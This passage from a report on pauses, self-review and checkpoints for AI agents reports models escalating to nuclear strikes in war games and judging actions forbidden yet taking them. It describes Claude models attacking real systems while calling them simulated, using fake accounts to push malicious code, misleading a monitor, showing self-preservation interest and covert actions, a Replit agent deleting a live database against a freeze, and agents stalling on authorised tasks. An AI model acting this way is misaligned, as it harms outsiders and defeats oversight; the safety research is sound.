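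An agent that knows a pause is coming may treat it as a deadline and rush to act first, as some traders may have done before China's trading halts. GPT-5.2's late attacks are the nearest thing to evidence that a language model might do this, though it faced a deadline rather than a pause.

### How much the answers vary anyway

If a model gives a calmer answer after a pause, the difference may only be random variation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, give an idea of how much answers vary with no pause and no change in the facts. They asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, in versions that changed the country or added framing sentences, and asked each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear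 force.

Of the models tested, the Chinese models ERNIE and GLM had the lowest and highest shares of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use, at 8% and 23%. Nearly all of these answers were threats. But a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of the questions it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

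In a small experiment, this variation can easily look like the effect of a pause. If an agent escalates in 20% of runs and a pause does nothing, there is still an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten runs with the pause will show no escalation. Reliably detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 runs with the pause and 200 without. Ten war games provide more information than ten single outcomes because each game contains hundreds of actions, but the actions within a game affect one another, so they aren't independent samples.

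Developers could use this variation by making an agent propose an action twice, independently, as suggested earlier. This might work well on DeepSeek, because 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions on which its runs disagreed about going nuclear. It would do less for Gemini, which was the most consistent model on the crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Asking again filters out unusual answers but not stable preferences, much as a low temperature does.

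Jensen and colleagues tested added text rather than pauses. Text saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response raised the rate of nuclear choices by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models. It made no significant difference in the other five. Added text can therefore make a model more aggressive as well as less aggressive, and a developer can't assume that two models will react alike.

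### When compulsory thinking backfires

The AI marshmallow test has far more runs than any other experiment on compulsory thinking. Manakina and colleagues tested 19,200 agents in groups of six, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. In half of the conditions, the agent had to ask itself a question every simulated minute before deciding whether to eat or wait, while in the others asking was optional. The researchers expected the requirement to help.

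Making the question compulsory led agents to give in more often. Their odds of eating in any given minute were 1.42 times as high as when the question was optional, with a 95% range of 1.35 to 1.50. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5% chance of eating in some minute with the optional question would become a 7% chance with the compulsory one. The difference over a whole game was modest, with 77.6% of agents holding out to the end when the question was optional and 74.1% when it was compulsory.

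Much of the problem arose at the start, when 13.6% of agents with the compulsory question ate immediately, compared with 11.4% of the others. Manakina and colleagues suggest that early deliberation may focus attention on the temptation. People similarly stay angry by going over a provocation. The researchers' explanation is a guess, because they didn't vary what the questions were about.

Eating a marshmallow is a poor stand-in for escalation. It harms nobody, and no opponent provokes the agent or retaliates. The game has a single tempting act, whereas escalation is a series of worsening steps. The researchers also gave many agents a character, such as a child or someone who craves sweets, and these characters made far more difference than the question did. An agent playing a child may eat the marshmallow because that suits the role. Like escalation, the test involves a choice between something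 immediate and a better result later, such as the clerk's choice between a satisfying threat and a refund. The result is good evidence that forced thinking can backfire, but we can infer little from its size about fraud reports or wars.

A smaller experiment found a backfire effect in a task closer to escalation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a strategy game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and the country was already winning comfortably, so a launch would only make its win certain. In some runs, the prompt also required the model to write out all its analysis in English or in Japanese. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a launch, with 30 runs in each cell.

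| Language of the prompt | No instruction about analysis | Written analysis in English | Written analysis in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 0% | 80% | 7% |

Touchent was mainly interested in language, and found that reasoning in Japanese led to far fewer launches than reasoning in English. Comparing the results along each row shows the effect of compulsory thinking. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English more than doubled launches when the prompt was in English, and raised them from none to 80% when it was in Japanese. Telling it to write it in Japanese made little difference compared with no instruction, so neither version clearly reduced launches.

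Among the English runs with no added instruction, the model launched in one of the 13 where it used moral terms such as "civilians" and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent chose the list of terms after reading the outputs, and the model may have used moral language because it was already leaning against a launch. Still, the pattern fits the war games, in which the subject of the thinking seemed to matter more than stopping to think.

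### Holding back the message instead of the decision

Software can also let an agent decide immediately but delay the decision's effect. In Laibson's formula, this delay changed the clerk's choice from a threat to a polite claim. A language model has no bad mood that gives immediate satisfaction extra weight, so the delay may have a quite different effect.

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had two agents play a continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earned 3 points a turn if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. An agent that defected while the other cooperated earned 5. The agents chose again every simulated second for a minute, but each choice took effect and reached the other agent only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. In the prompt, the researchers mentioned the delay and told each agent to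 maximise its own reward, but they didn't suggest exploiting the delay.

Both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated most when there was no delay. Cooperation fell sharply with delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed. The difference came from periods when one agent defected while the other still cooperated.

The payoffs explain the initial fall. An agent that defects gains 2 extra points a turn until the other agent's response takes effect, so a delay of D seconds gains it roughly 2 × D points in total, or about 10 points for a five-second delay. One agent noticed that its opponent hadn't retaliated, took this as a sign of "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and defected again.

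Cooperation didn't collapse at longer delays, although by the same calculation it should have. Nishimoto and colleagues think that feuds started less often because each retaliation took so long to arrive. They had given their agents agreeable personalities, and the agents usually went back to cooperating soon after a defection. A simple simulation based on this idea produced the same U-shaped curve, so the explanation could be right. But when the delay is 20 seconds, a defection and the response to it take 40 seconds, and the game lasted only 60. Some of the recovery may have happened just because there wasn't time for a feud. The researchers also ran only ten trials per delay, all with one combination of personality traits.

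The delay in this experiment only separated acts from their consequences. It gave the agents no time to think, because they kept making decisions every second. A company that held all its agent's messages for a day would create a similar delay in its dispute with the lamp seller. The hold would give someone a chance to catch a false report, but it would also delay every honest objection, and a dishonest seller could learn to exploit the delay.

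### Does longer reasoning make models safer?

Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer, and developers can adjust the amount. More reasoning has made models safer in some experiments and less safe in others, partly because the experiments test different dangers.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave two early reasoning models more time to reason while attackers tried to trick them into breaking their instructions. Many attacks succeeded less often as the reasoning got longer, in some cases almost never. Extra reasoning helped much less when a request exploited an ambiguity in the rules, because the model could reason its way to either answer.

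Long reasoning can also be a weakness. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, put a harmful request after a long, harmless puzzle. After reasoning through the puzzle, each of four reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, complied with the request at least 94% of the time. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer.

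Training models in what to reason about gives better results. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method, developers give a model written safety rules and have it produce answers whose reasoning refers to them. Another model picks out the best answers. The developers then train on these answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the rules by itself. Guan and colleagues (2024) reported that models trained in this way resisted more attempts to trick them than GPT-4o did, and also refused fewer harmless requests. A model that had only become more cautious would have refused more harmless requests.

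Schoen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to agents, with rules against deceiving users and secretly working against them. In tests across 26 settings, OpenAI's o3 model took such covert actions in 13% of runs before the training and 0.4% after. The training also made the model more likely to mention in its reasoning that someone might be testing it, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The reduction could therefore be smaller in real use.

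None of these experiments measured escalation in a dispute. But an agent that has learned to check its plans against a rule such as "do not make false accusations" does, without being prompted, roughly what a good reflection prompt is meant to make an agent do. If it skips the check or reasons badly, only a binding check, for example in separate software, would stop the action.

### Do the results apply to newer models?

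Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these experiments with stronger ones. The argument that a wait by itself changes nothing is the most likely to hold for the newer models, because it depends on how language models compute, not on how capable they are.

Elbaum and Panter's 57% figure should carry over least to newer models. Their model, Mistral-7B, is much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which usually reason before acting even without a prompt. A reflection prompt therefore adds little reasoning to these newer models and mostly changes what they reason about. A stronger model may follow the suggested topic more closely, or it may find reasons to disregard it when pursuing a goal, as Payne's models often did.

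Older results also give reason to doubt that a few added words will reduce escalation in every model. Rivera and colleagues tried seven changes to their game on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, including a warning that a nuclear strike on an agent's country would shut the agent down permanently. None significantly altered the average escalation score.

Closely related models can behave very differently in different tests. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games against Payne's other models and itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next version, never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions. The change of version may explain part of the difference, but the tests differ even more. Payne's games are long contests with a winner, while each of Jensen and colleagues' tests is a single question with a list of answers. A purchasing agent in the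 third week of a dispute is closer to the long contest. A company testing whether a reflection prompt works should use the model it actually deploys, late in a dispute, with the two refusals and the threat already in the context.

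## Why can a model call an action harmful and still take it?

A pause for self-review only helps if the agent's judgement affects what it does next. If a program paused the purchasing agent before it filed the fraud report and prompted it to check whether the report was honest, the agent could say it wasn't and file it anyway. Claude did something similar in Payne's war games when it described a dangerous spiral and then expanded its nuclear campaign. Researchers have since looked inside some smaller models for the link between judgement and action, and two organisations have investigated agents that acted against real people and companies.

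### Verdicts and actions inside three models

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, three models that anyone can download and inspect. Each scenario gave the model a simulated workplace task with facts, rules and tools. The model judged a proposed action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK in one version, and chose what to do next in the other. The researchers focused on actions that would work but break the rules. In 60 such scenarios, Gemma judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it every time. Mistral did so in 35 and Qwen in 16.

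When the models choose an action, their internal states still seem to contain information about whether it is forbidden, which is evidence against the explanation that they lose track of the rule. A model's internal state is the list of numbers it computes at each layer (5,120 in Qwen). The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate forbidden from permitted actions using states from the verdict version, then applied it to states from the action version. Given one forbidden and one permitted case, the classifier would rank them correctly about 88% of the time for Qwen, 84% for Gemma and 76% for Mistral, against 50% for guessing. These figures are for each model's best layer.

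The researchers then tested whether the verdict controls the action. They measured the verdict as

m = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

and worked out which small change to the internal state lowers m fastest. Adding that change pushes the model towards BLOCK. They worked out an action push in the same way, this time lowering the model's preference for the forbidden action over the alternatives. Finally, they applied pushes of equal size while the model was choosing an action, and compared the results:

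R = |effect of verdict push on action| / |effect of action push on action|

R was 2.1% in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral, although the verdict push reliably shifted the verdicts. In Gemma, the push's small effect on the action was in the opposite direction to the one expected. The result was similar when the verdict and the choice of action came in the same text. The researchers fixed the written verdict as BLOCK and strengthened the internal state behind it, but this changed the later choice no more than a random push did.

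The written verdict influenced the models' preference for the action much more than the state behind it did. In another test, the researchers made 120 swaps in each model, replacing the state just before the verdict with one from a matching scenario that had the opposite rule. In Mistral, the preference shifted strongly in the 10 swaps that flipped the written verdict and barely moved in the other 110. All three models also became less inclined towards the forbidden action when the researchers put the word BLOCK in the prompt instead of ALLOW.

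The experiment leaves open whether self-review can help, because the models that answered BLOCK but still preferred the action were responding to two separate prompts and couldn't see their verdict when they chose. Writing the verdict into the context may help, as other added text sometimes does. It is harder to say how much, because Chen and colleagues measured shifts in preference, which may be too small to change the choice. They also tested single decisions by fairly small models, so their results may not apply to an agent that has been working for hours.

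### Exercises that reached real targets

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving agents on such long runs. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had set them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open, and the models attacked systems that belonged to outsiders.

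Anthropic was most concerned about the run by Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. The model published harmful software where outsiders could install it, then got into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September 2026, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed, and instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. Biased reasoning here means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on.

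### Rerunning an agent from a chosen moment

A record of an agent's actions can't show what it would have done with different evidence. Researchers can test this by resampling, which means restarting the model many times from a chosen moment in the record, with or without an edit.

For the lamp dispute, they would copy the agent's context up to the moment before it filed the fraud report. They would run the model from there 100 times, then another 100 times with the courier's delivery record added. If the agent files the false report in 20 of the first 100 runs and 2 of the second, adding the delivery record makes the false report less likely. Resampling estimates P(action | context) from the earlier formula before and after one part of the context changes.

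The method has weaknesses. In the longer reruns, another model has to invent the results of the agent's actions, and those results may be unconvincing. The reruns also start from a record that already contains harmful steps, which may encourage further harmful steps.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, the model wrote in 88% of reruns that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. In one rerun it wrote that the site looked real, or was "a very complete simulation", and that it was proceeding regardless. It stopped only when told plainly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of reruns.

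Opus 4.7, another Claude model, had attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. Only evidence about permission therefore made a difference, not more evidence that the company was real.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Reruns that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
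| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the planned route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

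Nearly all of the 23% involved only reading pages or data, without changing anything or trying to get past a login. Opus 4.7 had a false belief about permission, and correcting it mostly stopped the attack. Mythos 5 is more worrying because its statements changed but its actions didn't.

### How a long run changes the reading of evidence

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. Anthropic showed each result from the run to a separate instance of the model, without the history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances classed 79% of the results as real. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

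The comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The separate instances had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it. The history also contained a fair reason to suspect a simulation, because the instructions said there was no internet access. But that reason should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, and the model's answers instead moved toward suspecting one.

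Anthropic stopped at many points in the transcript and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but in only about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900. The figure fell close to zero after software replaced the long context with a summary, then rose to about 40% after a second summary. A summary can therefore make an agent more or less likely to acknowledge a risk, probably depending on what the summary keeps.

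A research model that Anthropic uses internally showed a milder version of the same bias. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while separate instances classed 66% of the same evidence that way. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

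None of this settles whether Mythos 5 "knew" the internet was real. Anthropic used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found signs that the model treated the situation as real behind 44 of the 234 actions where its written reasoning mentioned a simulation. These tools can produce false descriptions, and the company treats the results as weak evidence.

### A similar gap in the UK tests

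In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its own cyber exercises had acted against real people. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to slip harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press that person to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

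In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran this case in a simulation. They edited the summary that the model works from after software shortens its context, adding up to 16 clarifications that said or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

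With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

The gap also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often carried on in situations where they answered that the attack would harm real people. But the gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models, all of them Claude.

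Mythos 5's explanations also contained a suspicious pattern of errors. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was fake, though many human programmers keep such files. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must have a solution and the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise, which assumes that the situation was an exercise in the first place. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument, and all of them favoured the view that the situation was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

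The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. Anthropic looked for such a cause but didn't find a clear one. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of the training episodes it checked. If training were rewarding them, they should have become more common as it went on, but they didn't.

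Anthropic thinks it made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It left them out partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and it now calls the decision a mistake. In later tests, the released model averaged about 4.1 on a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, while a version trained on more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

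### Are newer models better?

Both organisations built simulated exercises that tempt a model to target outsiders. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into someone's system. AISI's figures cover only attempts to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Anthropic's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
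| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

In both tests, the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved much better than Mythos 5. But the newer models' figures differ so much between the tests that neither test gives a good estimate of how often they would do harm in real use. The tests' different definitions explain some of the gap. Anthropic also warns that its test is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

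The newer models may simply recognise tests more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment, roughly whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of AISI's runs. The newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether these models have improved or become better at noticing tests. Anthropic gives more credit to changes in training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also highlights this disagreement.

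Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was fake. A model that does this might not take those actions against a real target. But Mythos 5 also wrote that the real internet was fake, so its successors' statements offer limited reassurance.

Newer models can behave worse than older ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders at a rate of 32%, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, both earlier OpenAI models. However, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its behaviour against real targets is especially hard to predict.

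### What to put in the pause

Asking an agent to review its own plan can lead it to find a better excuse for continuing. After Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked it why it was continuing. The model took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, without new evidence. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% compared with 13%). A log of self-reviews may therefore look more reassuring than it should.

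Specific questions seem to help more. Opus 4.7 answered that it had permission 75% of the time, but when Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it had none. In a reflection prompt, the purchasing agent could likewise be asked which document shows that the seller shipped nothing, although a truthful answer wouldn't guarantee that the agent drops the report.

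An acceptable way to give up may also help. Anthropic told its research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. When the model was restarted from the point where its original target had shut down, it quit within four turns every time. The purchasing agent should also be able to report that it couldn't get the refund. If its only instruction is to recover the money, it has a reason to keep looking for arguments for the fraud report.

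A fresh reviewer doesn't see the history that distorts the agent's reading of the evidence, but the agent's explanation can mislead the reviewer in the same way. Anthropic tested this with a monitor, another model that reads an agent's work afterwards and flags dangerous steps. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the talk of a simulation misled it. In the research model's case, however, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone, and caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm. A sensible compromise is to have one reviewer judge the action and the evidence without the explanation, and another read everything.

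New information should be explicit and arrive just before the action. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 to leave alone any system outside the exercise. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55% when there was one further turn in between, and in 40% when there were three. This decline may partly explain why one plain sentence worked in Anthropic's experiment while 16 clarifications failed in AISI's, where the clarifications were in a summary and the model then continued for up to 50 turns. The purchasing agent should therefore see the courier's delivery record immediately before the fraud form, even if it saw the record earlier in the dispute.

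## Which checkpoints in an agent loop change behaviour, and which are ignored?

A checkpoint can fail to prevent a harmful step in two ways. The check may not notice the step, or it may raise a warning that doesn't stop it. If a check notices a harmful step with probability d, and a warning stops the step with probability e, the step goes through with probability

1 − d·e

Suppose a check notices nine false fraud reports in ten, so d = 0.9.

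| What the warning does | e | False reports that go through |
|---|---|---|
| Goes into a log while the software files the report | 0 | 100% |
| Stops the report half the time | 0.5 | 55% |
| Always stops the report | 1 | 10% |

Better detection helps only in proportion to e. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 leaves the first row unchanged, lowers the second from 55% to 50.5%, and lowers the third from 10% to 1%. Doctors override about 90% of drug-interaction alerts, so e can't be much above 0.1 for those alerts. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) measured the two probabilities separately and found that common agent frameworks treat warnings as advisory by default, and that making them binding sharply cut harmful outcomes.

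The formula covers a single attempt, but an agent may be able to reword a blocked report and try again. If the check has an independent 10% chance of missing each version, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code in response to requests in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself.

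The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context. That text may have made a deletion less likely, but no software checked the agent's commands against it, so nothing blocked a deletion once the agent issued the command. SaaStr wrote that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit's platform. The platform also used one database for testing and live data, so a mistake during testing could destroy customers' records.

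Most of the details come from Lemkin, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* qualifies nearly all of them with "reportedly". But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when database searches came back empty. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible but false account of an earlier action.

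Replit, which had relied on an instruction alone, has since added a technical block. According to its documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can view it only through a read-only copy. This block works whatever the agent's context contains. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly by changing the structure of the test database, for example by removing a column, because publishing the app applies that change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user's approval, so protection against these changes depends on how carefully the user reads the warning.

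Other agent products let users put checks outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has "hooks", commands that the software runs at fixed points in the loop without relying on the model to run them.

### Telling an agent to stop and making it stop

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) directly compared an instruction with a block. They gave seven models simulated tasks in personnel and server management, such as paying a bonus or deleting a database. In 120 scenarios, the agent lacked a required detail, confirmation that an earlier step had worked, or permission. In another 24, the user had supplied what was needed, so the agent should have gone ahead.

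One group of agents had no policy on pausing, a second had a written instruction to pause, and a third had software that inspected each action before running it. The software looked for missing details, checked the state of the system, and used a separate model to judge whether the user had authorised the action. That model was given the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, which protects it from the kind of explanation that misled Anthropic's monitor. The table covers four of the seven models.

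| Model | Risky actions stopped: no policy / instruction / checkpoint | Authorised tasks done: no policy / instruction / checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 63% / 88% | 92% / 83% / 75% |

The checkpoint stopped the largest share of risky actions in all seven models, between 87.5% and 91%. The effect of the instruction was much harder to predict. With it, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more tasks than it did without the instruction.

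The figures for authorised tasks need caution, partly because there were so few tasks. Also, a block can't make an agent carry out more tasks than it would have attempted without one, yet Claude Opus 4.6 went from 29% without a block to 79% with one. Something else must have differed between the conditions, probably the agents' instructions. That difference could also have affected how many risky actions they attempted.

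### How one gate works

The JevAct gate, which *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes, is a more elaborate checkpoint. Its developers tested it mainly on simulated customer service, where an agent has to follow a company's policy while it talks to a customer played by another model. Each turn has four steps:

1. Propose. The agent proposes a message or an action, such as cancelling a booking.
2. Trigger. Software decides whether the proposal needs a check. It picks out actions that change records and attempts to give up on a case, and lets everything else through.
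3. Check. Code compares the proposal with the records, for instance to work out how long ago the customer booked. A separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel.
4. Commit or revise. If the proposal passes, the software carries it out. If not, the software discards it, tells the agent what was wrong and asks for another.

A large model writes the questions in advance from the company's policy. For the airline, it wrote 86 questions and rules for combining the answers, because the policy allows a cancellation if any one of several conditions holds. To limit false alarms, the system counts a requirement as missing only when the checking model estimates a 5% or lower chance that the agent has met it.

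The gate allows the agent two revisions for a change to the records and one for giving up, and then the software carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it also means that a forbidden change goes through if the agent proposes it three times in a row. In the formula, e is 1 for the first two attempts and 0 for the third. After the second warning, the software instructs the agent to reply to the customer instead of trying again, but doesn't enforce this. For something as serious as a fraud report, referring the case to a person when the revisions run out would be a safer default.

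On 114 telecom tasks, in which the agent helps a customer fix a phone problem, the gate improved results for all eight models. The share of tasks that a model solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. It rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. On 50 airline tasks, the same measure rose for four models and fell for two. The telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may depend on how the simulated customer behaves.

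These tests measure rule-following and task success, not escalation, and a gate that improves the first two could make escalation more likely. On the telecom tasks, agents usually fail by giving up too early, so part of the gate sends the agent back if it has skipped a troubleshooting step. The developers switched this part off for the airline tasks because, in successful runs, it had flagged 26% of the agent's attempts to give up or hand the customer over. A purchasing agent may also be right when it reports that it can't get the refund, and if a gate sends it back to try everything else first, it may try a threat next.

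### Was it the check or the second try?

The developers also estimated how many wrong actions the gate detects, using 260 airline actions they had already labelled as right or wrong. The checking model's questions flagged 2 of the 159 right actions and caught 32 of the 101 wrong ones, so d is about 0.32 for the questions alone. More accurate answers would help only up to a point, because 42 of the wrong actions would have passed every question even with correct answers. The questions covered the airline's policy, and an action can comply with the policy without being what the customer asked for.

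The gate may also help simply because every warning gives the agent a second try, whether or not the warning is correct. To test this, the developers used an empty warning, which flagged every change to the records once, right or wrong. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs was 26% with no gate, 28% with the empty warning and 40% with the full gate. With gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the empty warning raised the share from 32% to 42%, and both random warnings and the full gate raised it by as much.

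The empty warning is about as close as these studies come to testing a pause alone. It differs from a simple wait because the agent receives new text and has to answer again, but it gives no information about whether the action was wrong. One model improved with this warning, while the other needed to be told what was wrong. A developer who only compares results before and after adding a reviewer could easily credit the reviewer with an improvement that came from asking the agent twice.

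In a smaller test with GPT-4.1, where each task ran once, the agent solved 50% of airline tasks without the gate and 72% with it. The code checks alone reached 68%, and the questions alone reached 57%. If that result holds up, the purchasing agent's company should start with checks that ordinary software can do, such as whether the courier's record shows a delivery, before paying for a model to judge the dispute.

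### Giving the agent permission to quit

An agent may also stop itself if its instructions make stopping acceptable. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with 144 simulated tasks, such as withdrawing Bitcoin or giving someone access for a delivery. The requests were innocent but left out details that mattered. The agents' instructions either didn't mention quitting, allowed them to quit at any time, or ordered them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely. Another model gave each run one score from 0 to 3 for safety and another for helpfulness.

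Offering the option raised safety by 0.17 on average. The explicit order raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effects varied widely between models, as these results for the explicit order show.

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
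| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness. The six commercial models lost about 0.10 on average, while five of the six tests on freely downloadable models showed a small gain, and in most of those the models rarely quit. The figure of 0.03 combines the two groups, so it doesn't represent either one well.

Surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 72% of its tasks and remained as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that the models mostly quit tasks they would have failed anyway, and the low initial helpfulness scores fit that explanation. But every task was designed to be risky, so the experiment can't show how often the same order would make an agent abandon an ordinary purchase. Agents can also ignore the order, and Llama 3.1 8B did so every time.

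### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

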